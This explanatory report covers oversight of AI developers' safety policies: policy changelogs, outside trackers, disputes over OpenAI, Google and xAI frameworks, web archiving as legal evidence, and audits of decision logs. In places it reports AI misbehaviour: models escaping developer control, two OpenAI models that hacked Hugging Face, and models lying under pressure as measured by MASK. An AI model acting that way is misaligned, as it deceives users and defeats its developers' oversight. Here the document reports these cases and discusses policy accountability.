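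The last step exists because of cases like version 2.2. If Anthropic had said in its changelog that it expected to apply the ASL-3 standard for the first time that month, readers would have learned about the timing from the company instead of its critics.

Suppose that the developer of Heron decides that its rule on retesting, which it had to waive in April, is too strict. In June it changes the rule and publishes this notice:

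| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | 2.1 replaced by 2.2; both remain online |
| Change | After minor retraining, a 100-task recheck can replace the full 300-task evaluation. |
| Direction | Weakened |
| Reason | Full evaluations delay small fixes, such as reducing needless refusals. |
| Proposed and approved by | Proposed by the head of safety; approved by the board, with one member opposed |
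| Approved | 1 June 2027 |
| Published | 4 June 2027 |
| Takes effect | 18 June 2027 |
| Decisions it could affect | An updated version of Heron, planned for July |
| Files | Redline and hashes, sent to all witnesses on 4 June |

A reader can tell from this notice that the old rule still applied to Heron's release in April, so the company can't use the new one to excuse a missing evaluation. Outsiders also have two weeks to object before the change takes effect. They might point out that a score based on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

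The company shouldn't have to wait two weeks to make a rule stricter, since a delay would only prolong the risk. If it urgently needs to relax a rule, it can issue a waiver for one model, with an expiry date, while the permanent change goes through the normal process.

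## Tracking policy changes from outside the company

Heron's developer gave two weeks' notice of its weaker retesting rule, but the notice is useful only if someone outside the company reads it. Several small projects, called trackers, monitor AI developers' safety policies and report when a company changes one or departs from it.

### Edits, compliance and grades

Tracking edits means finding out what changed in a document, which requires the old and new texts but not much judgement. Tracking compliance means comparing a company's conduct with its policy, so the tracker has to interpret the policy and find out what the company did. Grading means judging how good a policy is or how responsibly a company behaves, which requires a standard from outside the policy. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and the study that scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria are both examples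 of grading.

A company can comply with a bad policy. If every xAI model had stayed under the company's 50% limit on dishonesty, xAI would have kept its promise, but a grader could still mark it down for setting a limit that allows a model to lie 49% of the time.

### The existing trackers

| Tracker | What it covers | Who judges | What readers can find there | Signs of recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
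| Watchtower | Changes to safety policies, and violations of them | The Midas Project | An analysis of each case | New findings in 2026 |
| Seoul Tracker | Whether companies kept their Seoul promises | The Midas Project | An assessment of each company | Findings published in February 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | What developers do about safety | Its founder | Scores, and blog posts that quote policies | Blog post in September 2025 |
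| METR's list and comparison | Published safety frameworks | METR | Links to the frameworks, and excerpts sorted by topic | Comparison revised in December 2025; list includes a July 2026 policy |
| AGORA | Laws and company policies on AI | Its editors | Plain-text copies, including some superseded policies | Includes laws from 2025 |

The Midas Project, founded in early 2024, relies on donations and a mostly volunteer staff. Its Watchtower tracks edits and compliance. Its Seoul Tracker divides the Seoul promise into five components and assesses each company against them. The Midas Project (2025) announced in a press release that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

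AI Lab Watch began in 2024 as one person's unfunded project. It mainly grades companies, but its founder has also used the project's blog to report edits and possible violations.

METR sorts excerpts from twelve frameworks under nine headings, such as the conditions for halting development. It gives page numbers for many of the excerpts, so readers can check them against the originals. Each edition of the comparison can go out of date quickly. The December 2025 edition covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, and both companies had replaced those documents by the end of February 2026. METR also keeps a list of links to the frameworks.

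AGORA is most useful for finding old texts. Its copy of the first Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) still contains the promise to test fine-tuned models, a promise OpenAI later dropped. According to AGORA, its copies are unofficial and may omit tables and footnotes.

### OpenAI's disputed safeguards

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depends largely on one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table lists the risks of each capability in one column and the required safeguards in another. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, and it sets no further condition. The risk column, however, describes the danger of such a model escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with"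 long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

When OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex in February 2026, it announced in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as High for cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". In the full safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI explained its claim of ambiguity by saying it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

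The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which would also violate SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, and should have clarified the rule before the release. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

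The documents support the Midas Project's reading of the table, but not conclusively. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response if a model also has High capability in any tracked area. That resembles the rule OpenAI says it intended. But if OpenAI had wanted the same condition for cybersecurity, it could have put it in the safeguards column.

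The documents also show that OpenAI's protections were incomplete. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a full report on internal deployment risks.

OpenAI had no robust test for whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Its safety report described signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in cybersecurity exercises, and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. Neither finding proves that the model could carry out a whole attack without direction. To judge its autonomy, an outsider would need to see the test results and the experts' reasoning. Drafts or minutes from April 2025 could show whether OpenAI had always intended the narrower rule.

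The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, the Midas Project's founder said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Neither model was GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident does not show what that model could do in February.

The founder also thought that the models had reached the framework's higher, "Critical" threshold, but conceded that its wording was open to dispute. One part of the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the models may not have demonstrated the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the threshold, but promised to publish a technical report after its review.

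### Google's updated Deep Think

The Deep Think finding depends much more on information that only the company has. According to Gallagher, Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Deep Think update of 12 February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

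Google had published its evaluations the previous November in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A spokesperson told the Midas Project that those evaluations applied to Deep Think because it ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had described Deep Think as an optional setting of that model.

*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google corrected its initial statement. Google then said that the increase in capability did not technically trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had run additional tests anyway and would share them shortly.

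A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along.

The public scores show a large increase in performance on one test, but not which model produced it, because a model can also score higher by spending more computing time on each answer. Google's deployment records could show which weights were running, and its unpublished test results could show which risks Google had checked. The Midas Project had good reason to question Google but could not prove a violation without this evidence.

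Google issued version 3.1 of its framework that April. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update explains more clearly when and how the company reassesses new model versions.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The evidence for the xAI finding comes almost entirely from the company's own documents. In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one example, a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant must tell a tourist whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

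xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, introduced a model for coding that scored 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from AI Lab Watch, quotes xAI's reasons for releasing it. The model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and xAI didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the company saw no serious concern. The post objects that the limit did not depend on a model's capabilities or purpose. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model may be a greater risk when it acts as an agent. The blog's version of the post| notes that xAI had not replied.

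People outside the company can see that 71.9% is above the 50% limit. But a tracker should read the whole framework before calling a limit absolute, because an exception may be several pages away. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the August document on 31 December, keeps the 50% limit. In the section on deployment decisions, however, xAI accepts that the expected benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark.

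The AI Lab Watch post also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned models. This criticism is about the policy and would apply even if Grok Code Fast 1 had scored 10%.

### Running a tracker

A tracker needs a list of every page and PDF to watch, including the index pages where companies announce new files. xAI published its August and December frameworks as separate files under different names, so a program that watched only the August PDF would have missed its replacement. The list should also include model cards and safety reports, since OpenAI used one to explain how it interpreted its Preparedness Framework. Some companies have separate frameworks for regulators, which also belong on the list.

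The tracker can check its own history against any list of versions the company publishes. For example, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four dated versions of its framework, from May 2024 to April 2026, so a tracker that has only three has missed one.

Software can regularly check policies for changes. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* has monitored the terms and policies of AI services since 11 November 2025, and checks 56 documents from 12 services twice a day. At each check, a tracker should save the original file with the time and a hash, extract the text and compare it with the previous version. ConductAtlas, another tracker, uses a useful format in its entry *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which includes a stored snapshot, the capture time to the second and a hash.

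The tracker should keep its own dates separate from the company's. The ConductAtlas entry lists 6 July 2026 as both the day tracking began and the day the card was last updated, although Google published the card in February. Google may have edited the card that day, but if it didn't, readers could mistake the start of tracking for an edit.

Text extraction introduces errors. AGORA's copy of OpenAI's first framework sometimes has "Al", with a lowercase L, instead of "AI", and question marks in place of some hyphens. A comparison with a cleaner copy would flag each of these as an edit. Tables are a bigger problem. If software merged the two columns in OpenAI's cybersecurity row, the condition about autonomy could appear to apply to the safeguards. A reviewer should check the original before reporting a change.

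The reviewer should mainly ask whether the new text allows something the old text prohibited, or requires less than before. A second person should check the answer, as with AGORA's summaries and subject tags. The published entry should quote both texts, as in a table of commitments.

A tracker can report a plain edit to a policy immediately. Before alleging a violation, it should send the company the relevant passages, ask specific questions and set a deadline for replying. It should publish the answer next to the allegation, and say so if the company doesn't answer. If the company changes its answer, as Google did over Deep Think, the tracker should keep both versions with their dates.

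Nolan's February article is a good model for corrections. On the day it appeared, *Fortune* moved OpenAI's denial higher and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. It explained both changes in a dated note.

Trackers make mistakes too. Gallagher writes that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold. Gallagher presumably means the dishonesty rate, which is what the threshold limits. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because an answer can also be evasive. According to the AI Lab Watch post, Grok 2's answers were dishonest 63% of the time, honest 14% of the time and neither 23% of the time.

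### How often to check

The time between checks limits how precisely a tracker can date an edit. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025. The AI Lab Watch post reports that the first version credited the UK AI Security Institute with testing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. xAI removed the institute's name on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change or updating the date on the card.

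Suppose that xAI made the edit at 15:00 on Thursday 21 August. The table shows what trackers with different schedules would have found.

| Schedule | Last check with the old text | First check with the new text | What the tracker would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mondays at 09:00 | None | 25 August | Nothing about the edit, because it never saw the old text |
| Every day at 09:00 | 21 August, 09:00 | 22 August, 09:00 | xAI made the edit on 21 or 22 August |
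| Every day at 09:00 and 21:00 | 21 August, 09:00 | 21 August, 21:00 | xAI made the edit on 21 August |

If a version stays online for two days, a weekly check has a two in seven chance (29%) of catching it. A daily check will catch it unless the check fails. A failed check also widens the range of possible dates for an edit. If the daily tracker could not load the card on 22 August, its records would show only that xAI made the edit between the mornings of 21 and 23 August.

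Some versions disappear even faster. On 18 November 2025, Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro appeared online and came down before the official launch. A user in *Bluesky Thread* (2025) found a copy in a web archive, but a tracker that checked twice a day could easily have missed the card.

A few hours can matter if a company changes a rule on the day it releases a model. Suppose a developer releases a model at 14:00, and a tracker finds the old rule at 09:00 and a weaker one at 21:00. The tracker can prove that the rule changed that day, but not whether it changed before the release, so it should report the two capture times instead of guessing. Hourly checks on frameworks and model cards would narrow the range and take little work because there are so few of these documents.

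### How trackers fail

If a company moves a page or blocks automated visits, badly designed tracking software may report "no change" even though it never loaded the page. Open Terms Archive asks volunteers to help restore documents that its software can no longer track. Every tracker should publish its failed checks so that readers don't mistake a gap in the record for a period without edits.

Too many alerts can be as harmful as too few. Checking 56 documents twice a day means about 41,000 checks a year. If 1% of them raised a false alarm because of a new menu or a badly extracted table, reviewers would have to dismiss about 400 alerts a year and might start to skim them. Software can safely ignore menus and page numbers, but it should not ignore short edits, since Meta narrowed the scope of its framework by deleting only a few words.

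Some disputes are about what a published policy means. The Midas Project has a stake in these disputes because it also campaigns for AI companies to change their behavior, and it gathered more than 10,000 signatures for an open letter to OpenAI. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but readers should check its interpretation against the policy itself. A tracker can make this easier by describing edits separately from its opinion of the company.

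Outside trackers are constantly at risk of running short of money and staff. A project that depends on one person may stop when that person changes jobs, and volunteers may lose interest between scandals. A tracker should put the date of its last successful check on every page, because readers might otherwise take an abandoned site as evidence that nothing has changed. It should also let others download its whole collection so that someone else can continue the work.

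A tracker's record is usually as easy to edit as a company's. Its staff could correct a mistaken accusation without noting the change, or alter a capture time to support their case. A company accused of a secret edit could reasonably ask for proof that the tracker's old copy is genuine. The tracker can keep its captures and corrections in an append-only log and send each day's hash to another tracker. The log will not prove that the first copy was accurate, but a matching copy captured independently by another tracker could support it.

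## Proving what a web page said on a given date

If a developer denies that an old policy ever existed, a tracker needs a copy that someone else made. Trackers usually look in the Wayback Machine, a free archive of web pages run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco. The Archive celebrated its trillionth page in October 2025 and captures about 800 million more every day, according to slides by Edwards (2026), who manages its infrastructure. Even a genuine capture can show something that visitors never saw. US courts often accept these captures, but usually only after someone has vouched for them.

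### How the Wayback Machine captures a page

The Archive's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, works through a queue of addresses. It downloads each page, saves the server's response to a file and adds any new links to the queue, as Aturban, Klein and colleagues explain in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*. People can also request an immediate capture through Save Page Now.

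The address of each capture contains a timestamp showing when the crawler fetched the page's main file. For example, 20180618094908 means 09:49:08 GMT on 18 June 2018. The page's owner may have written the text that morning or years earlier.

The main file holds most of the text on a simple page, but images, style sheets and scripts are separate files that the crawler may fetch at other times. When someone opens a capture, the Archive's software assembles the page from the copies closest in time to the main file. On the page with the 2018 timestamp, the logo dates from three minutes after the text, but in other cases the difference is many years. An old logo rarely matters, but if a developer publishes its table of risk thresholds as an image, the archived page could combine March's text with June's table, even though no visitor ever saw the two together.

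The combination can also change later, as the Archive adds or loses files. Aturban and colleagues opened 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days, and hashed everything each page loaded. They got more than one hash for 88.45% of the pages, and a different hash every time for about one in six of those. Scripts and the archives' own banners also change what a page loads, so a changed hash is not evidence of tampering. An ordinary hash of an archived page, as a browser displays it, is therefore nearly useless for checking whether anyone has altered the page. A PDF is much easier to check because it is a single file.

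### Why a capture may be incomplete or missing

Many modern pages use scripts to load content in the visitor's browser. If the crawler misses a script or the data the script fetches, part of the capture may be blank. In *Old websites seldom die*, a guide for Michigan lawyers, Peplinski notes that the text often survives even when the images do not. The crawler also can't reach pages that require a password.

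Some websites block the crawler. *The Wayback Machine faces another threat from AI* (2026) reports that news sites have been blocking it because of AI. Site owners can also use the Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form to ask it to exclude their pages. If a developer did this, a tracker that only links to captures could lose its evidence.

Gaps between captures are common too, because the crawler visits some sites much more often than others, according to *Wayback Machine*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. For these reasons, a missing capture is weak evidence that a page did not exist.

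### Changing what an archived page displays

In 2017, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner changed what everyone saw when opening the Internet Archive's 2011 capture of reuters.com, without altering the Archive's stored files. Their paper, *Rewriting History*, explains that the original page had loaded content from a second domain, which nobody owned any longer. The researchers bought that domain, and the archived page then displayed their images and text. They disabled the attack once they knew that it worked. The Archive responded by instructing browsers not to load live content into captures, and it added a feature that shows when it saved each part of a page.

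*The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) studied whether website owners could manipulate captures of their own pages. The researchers asked each of eight archives to save at least 195 pages from domains the researchers controlled. Each page had an address that nobody could guess, so its first visitor was almost certainly the archive's crawler. The Wayback Machine's crawlers came from 19 IP addresses, all on the Internet Archive's own network, so a website could easily recognize them and send them a different page from the one it shows to people.

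Another method worked at all eight archives. A web page can include a script and a security rule that blocks the script. The archives discarded the rule when they copied the page, so the script ran only in the archived version, where it could rewrite the text.

At seven of the eight archives, including the Wayback Machine, such scripts could also load new material after the capture, so a page's owner could change an old capture at any time. Only Archive.Today prevented this, because it removes scripts from the pages it saves.

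The researchers attacked only their own pages and don't report that any company has used these methods. They warned the archives in April 2025. Perma.cc, which Harvard's Library Innovation Lab runs, has since issued several fixes, and the Internet Archive discussed possible defenses with the researchers.

A malicious script stays in the capture's code, although Kirchner and colleagues say that even experts would find it hard to spot. Sending the crawler a different page leaves no such trace. The best protection is for someone to make a second copy over an ordinary internet connection, because the website could not easily tell that person from any other visitor.

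Hackers broke into the Internet Archive in October 2024, stole the login credentials of 31 million accounts and defaced its landing page. Neither the credentials nor the landing page is part of the web collection, and Kirchner and colleagues mention no damage to the captures. The breach is therefore a weak reason to reject a capture, but outsiders largely have to trust the Archive on whether its collection is intact.

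The same problem arose in 2018, when the television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with her old blog posts, the archived copies or both. The Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues point out that the Archive's case could have been stronger if an independent service had been checking those copies.

### What US courts have accepted

Lawyers who oppose a capture usually argue that it is unauthenticated or that it is hearsay. A capture is unauthenticated if nobody has shown that it is what the other side claims it is. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party uses to prove that what the statement asserts is true.

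Both objections came up in *Telewizja Polska v. EchoStar* (2004), in which EchoStar offered captures from 2001 to show what Polska's website had contained. Stanford CIS (2004) reports that Magistrate Judge Arlander Keys rejected the hearsay objection because the captures merely showed what Polska had posted. He added that Polska could not exclude its own earlier statements as hearsay. To authenticate the captures, he accepted an affidavit (a sworn written statement) from an Archive employee. Internet for Lawyers' *Looking For Evidence in Virtual Places* mentions an account that the trial judge later overruled Keys, but reports finding no written decision.

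In *Novak v. Tucows* (2007), a man who had temporarily lost control of the domain petswarehouse.com sued his domain registrar. He represented himself and submitted printouts from the Internet Archive. The judge excluded them as unauthenticated hearsay, according to Plagiarism Today's *Internet Archive Ruled Inadmissible*.

In *United States v. Bansal* (2011), the prosecution called a witness who knew from personal experience how the Wayback Machine worked and how reliable its contents were. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this testimony was enough to authenticate screenshots from the archive.

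In the trademark case *Specht v. Google*, the plaintiffs offered printouts without an affidavit from the Archive. The trial court refused to consider them in 2010, according to eDiscovery Law's *Specht v. Google*. The Seventh Circuit found this reasonable in 2014. Page Vault's *The Wayback Machine* quotes the Seventh Circuit's view that the trial court could require authentication by "someone with personal knowledge of reliability of the archive service".

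In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), prosecutors used the Internet Archive's screenshots of websites that the defendant had registered for a fraud involving fake clicks on advertisements. Justia's *Federal Appeals Court Finds that the Internet Archive May be Used* describes how the Archive's office manager explained its methods to the jury and compared the screenshots with the Archive's own records. Gasperini argued that in 2009 the Second Circuit had upheld the exclusion of similar screenshots. The court replied that this time a witness had authenticated them. Gasperini's lawyers could cross-examine her, and the jury could decide how much weight the screenshots deserved.

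These courts accepted captures when they had heard from someone who knew how the Archive worked, and refused them when they had not. Anyone who wants to use a capture of a safety policy in court should therefore arrange for a witness or a sworn statement early.

### Affidavits, judicial notice and certificates

The Internet Archive sells affidavits that authenticate printouts of its captures. A 2013 copy of its policy lists a fee of $250 per request, plus $20 for each web address, or $30 if it leads to a file such as a PDF. Notarization costs another $100. LexisNexis' *Internet Archive Wayback Machine Helps Lawyers Go Back in Time* (2019) gives the same prices, but they may have changed since. At those rates, an affidavit for two captures of a policy page and two of the policy's PDF would cost $350, or $450 with notarization.

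Because these requests take up its staff's time, the Archive asks lawyers to try two alternatives first. They can ask the other side to agree that the capture is authentic, or ask the court to take judicial notice, which means accepting a fact without further proof. Under the federal rules, a court may do this if the fact is generally known or comes from a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned".

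Peplinski lists many trial courts that have taken judicial notice of Wayback captures, but the Fifth Circuit ruled against the practice in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (Higginbotham, 2022). A company had bid $177,500 in an auction and then refused to pay. The trial judge took judicial notice of the auction's terms as shown in a Wayback capture. Those terms appeared to limit what the company owed to 20% of its bid. The appeals court ruled that a private internet archive does not meet the standard for judicial notice, but its opinion also mentions that the Internet Archive provides affidavits. Eleven months later, a judge in Mississippi, which is in the same circuit, refused to strike an exhibit consisting of such an affidavit, according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion to Strike Trial Exhibit Which Was Wayback Machine Affidavit Denied* (2023).

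Since 1 December 2017, parties in federal courts have also been able to authenticate electronic records with a written certificate (Proskauer, *New Rules Tackle Authentication of Electronic Data*). *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) illustrates the need for such certificates with the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, a soldier who had leaked documents to WikiLeaks. The judge would admit a Wayback capture of a WikiLeaks page only if the prosecution brought a witness from San Francisco to Maryland to authenticate it.

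Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, such as web page captures. A qualified person certifies that the process produces accurate results. Joseph says in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that the certificate must set out the person's qualifications, the process they followed and what they would say in court. The other side must receive reasonable notice so that it can challenge the certificate.

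Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that a copy of a file or other data has the same hash as the original. If a tracker offered a policy PDF in court, this certificate would show that the exhibit matched the file on the tracker's server, but not that the file came from the developer's website. To prove the file's origin, the tracker would need a witness or a Rule 902(13) certificate to describe how its software downloads and stores files.

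### Two captures of Anthropic's policy page

Anyone who relies on a capture, including a court, has to decide whether it is authentic, whether visitors saw the same text and whether the text is true. An affidavit or certificate helps only with authenticity. The official notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* give the example of a defamation case in which the plaintiff proves that a printout of a web page is authentic, but the defendant can still argue that someone else put the statement there.

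The table compares a real copy of the page about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, stored on 1 July 2026, with an invented copy dated 20 July.

| Part of the page | Real copy, 1 July | Invented capture, 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| "Last updated" date | 26 May 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Newest version listed | 3.3, effective 26 May | 3.4, effective 8 July |
| Newest changelog note | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Revised threshold for AI research |

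If both copies are authentic, they show that the page served on Anthropic's website changed between 1 and 20 July. The 8 July date falls within that period, but the copies can't confirm it because Anthropic entered the date itself.

If another capture, from 12 July, still listed version 3.3 as the newest, the edit would have happened between 12 and 20 July. Anthropic would then seem to have broken its own rule to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Before making that accusation, a tracker should look for a matching copy in another archive, in case the crawler received an outdated page.

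Time zones matter when the dates are close. A capture timestamped 03:00 GMT on 9 July would show the page as it was at 20:00 on 8 July in California. If the page still listed version 3.3, Anthropic would have had four hours left to publish on time.

A tracker could check whether visitors saw the same text on 20 July by looking for copies that people made over ordinary connections. Anthropic might also confirm that they did. The company has little reason to deny a change it announced in its own changelog, but a developer that had edited its policy without telling anyone might dispute the capture.

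A capture doesn't show that the page's text is true. The invented capture would be evidence that Anthropic told the public that version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, but not that its staff started following the new version that day. Only internal records or testimony could show that. In many disputes this doesn't matter, because proving that a developer made a promise only requires proving that it published the promise. The hearsay objection is also weaker in such cases, as it was in *Telewizja Polska*.

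The two copies would miss any version published and replaced between them, and they wouldn't show who made the edit or when the board approved the new policy.

The archived pages link to PDFs of the policy but don't contain its text. A reader who follows a link may get a copy of the PDF from a different date, or none at all. To compare the wording of versions 3.3 and 3.4, the reader needs a dated copy of each PDF.

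### How to capture a policy page

Anyone who might later have to prove what a policy said should do the following on the day they see it:

1. Save the page in two independent archives within a few minutes. The Wayback Machine and Perma.cc are a good pair, because known organizations operate them and could provide a witness. Archive.Today is useful as a third copy, since it removes scripts, but its operator is unknown. Perma.cc charges after the first ten pages. Save Page Now allows 150 captures a day without an account, according to Archive Team's *Internet Archive*.
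2. Open both captures and check that the full text is there.
3. Download the original PDF from the developer's website over an ordinary connection, and save the PDF's own address in both archives.
4. Calculate the PDF's hash. Keep the downloaded file unchanged and make any notes on a copy.
5. Get a timestamp for the hash from an outside authority, and keep the receipt with the file.
6. Write and sign a note that gives the name of the person who made the copy, the web address, the time in UTC, and the software and internet connection they used.

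The lawyer who will argue the case should not make the copy because, as Peplinski points out, a lawyer can't also be a witness in the same case. A signed note is necessary because Save Page Now requests are anonymous, so the Archive may be unable to say who asked for a capture.

The bidder in the auction case had no such witness. Besides the Wayback capture, the bidder offered a printout of terms that the auctioneer's office manager had found on another company's website after the auction. The appeals court held that the office manager could not authenticate the printout because she had no personal knowledge of the terms that applied to the sale. Someone who had downloaded the terms on the day of the auction could have testified to what the website showed.

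## Auditing the record

A dated copy of a safety policy shows what a developer promised. Checking whether the developer kept the promise requires comparing the policy with the company's internal decision records, which few outsiders have done at AI companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found in December 2025 that outside checks mostly covered the abilities of particular models and information security, with little evidence that they covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

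The paper distinguishes between audits of models, the systems around them, and governance. Checking a decision log is mainly a governance audit, which the paper rates as the cheapest and least disruptive of the three. The findings of a governance audit also stay valid longer, because a company changes its approval procedures less often than its models.

### An audit of the Heron log

Suppose that an outside auditor examines Heron's log in July 2027, and that the company never ran the full evaluation due on 20 May.

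The auditor first asks the regulator and the other witnesses for the hashes they saved, and checks that the log still produces them. If it does, nobody has changed the anchored entries. The witnesses also know how many entries the log has, so the company can't leave one out without the auditor noticing.

Next, the auditor compares the entries with sources that the log's owner does not solely control. The computing cluster's records show how often testers ran the 300 tasks, and the cloud provider's bill shows roughly how much computing they used. The deployment system shows which weights went live and when. The auditor also privately interviews the evaluator who objected and asks whether entry 3 describes the objection fairly.

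In the third step, the auditor lists every model version that the deployment system has made available to anyone and checks that each has a valid approval. Heron has an approval, but it relies on the waiver that expired on 20 May, so the company has been running Heron without valid permission since 21 May. An auditor who checked only that an approval existed would have missed this.

The list should include models that only staff can use. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an article about METR's work at Anthropic, Brinsa (2026) considers the day a model became available to most employees one of the most useful dates in that work. Public launches don't reveal that date.

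Finally, the auditor judges whether the evidence supported each decision. Both of Heron's scores were below 60%, so the conclusion about the threshold is defensible. The waiver is harder to defend because the recheck it relied on used only 50 tasks.

| Step | Alteration | Backdating | Omission | Selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the log against outside anchors | Catches changes made after an anchor | Catches an entry that claims to be older than an anchor that doesn't cover it | No | Catches withheld entries, but not withheld files |
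| Match entries with independent sources | Sometimes, if the original facts survive elsewhere | Catches dates that conflict with other records | Catches events that another system recorded or a witness remembers | Sometimes, if staff mention a missing document |
| Search for releases with no approval | No | No | Catches missing approvals and unlogged releases | No |
| Judge the evidence | No | Sometimes, if a memo mentions a result that didn't exist yet | Sometimes, if a conclusion cites an unlogged test | Catches a public summary that doesn't match the full evidence |

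### How many decisions to check

A large developer may make too many decisions for an auditor to read all of them. If a share p of the decisions lack a valid approval, and the auditor picks n at random from a large set, the chance of finding at least one unapproved decision is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and a sample of 60, this is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs to check 149 decisions.

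Even if all 60 sampled decisions have approvals, almost 5% of all decisions could still lack one, since at that rate a sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in 20.

The auditor should build the list of decisions from the deployment system, because a sample of log entries can't include a decision that nobody logged. The auditor should also choose the sample after the company has anchored the log. Otherwise, staff could alter the chosen entries before handing them over.

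Sampling is a poor way to check major releases. If a company made 1,000 decisions in a year, a sample of 60 would have only a 6% chance of including the release of its most dangerous model. The internal audit paper cites an estimate of one major release about every 110 days, or roughly three a year. Even if a company now releases models four times as often, an auditor can check every one.

Sampling is just as poor at finding rare incidents. After security incidents in 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents. A random sample of 149 runs would have had about a 0.3% chance of including any of the three. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. An auditor should ask the same questions, because even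 a complete search covers only the runs on the list.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
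| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access to the company's systems and processes | Similar conclusions, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That no materially significant deception took place | Not yet feasible |

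Depending on the level, auditors might need to examine a model's internal workings, training, computing budgets and governance records, and to interview staff. A company can protect its secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

A tamper-evident log would help an auditor reach AAL-2, since the auditor would no longer have to take the company's word for when it made a decision. The log could not get an audit to AAL-4, because a company set on deception could keep a whole project out of it.

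Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse when one no longer holds. A finding about version d09e of Heron would lapse as soon as engineers retrained the model. The proposal is ambitious, and several of its authors work at organizations that might carry out such audits, including METR. But the scale is useful even to readers who doubt the top levels are achievable, because it discourages companies from presenting a quick review as a full audit.

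### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic limits the yearly outside review under its Responsible Scaling Policy to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check whether the company published a risk report every three to six months, whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it, and whether it went to the board. With a good decision log, the reviewer could check all this in minutes. But a badly reasoned risk report would pass if the right people signed it on time. The policy also doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the reviewer's findings.

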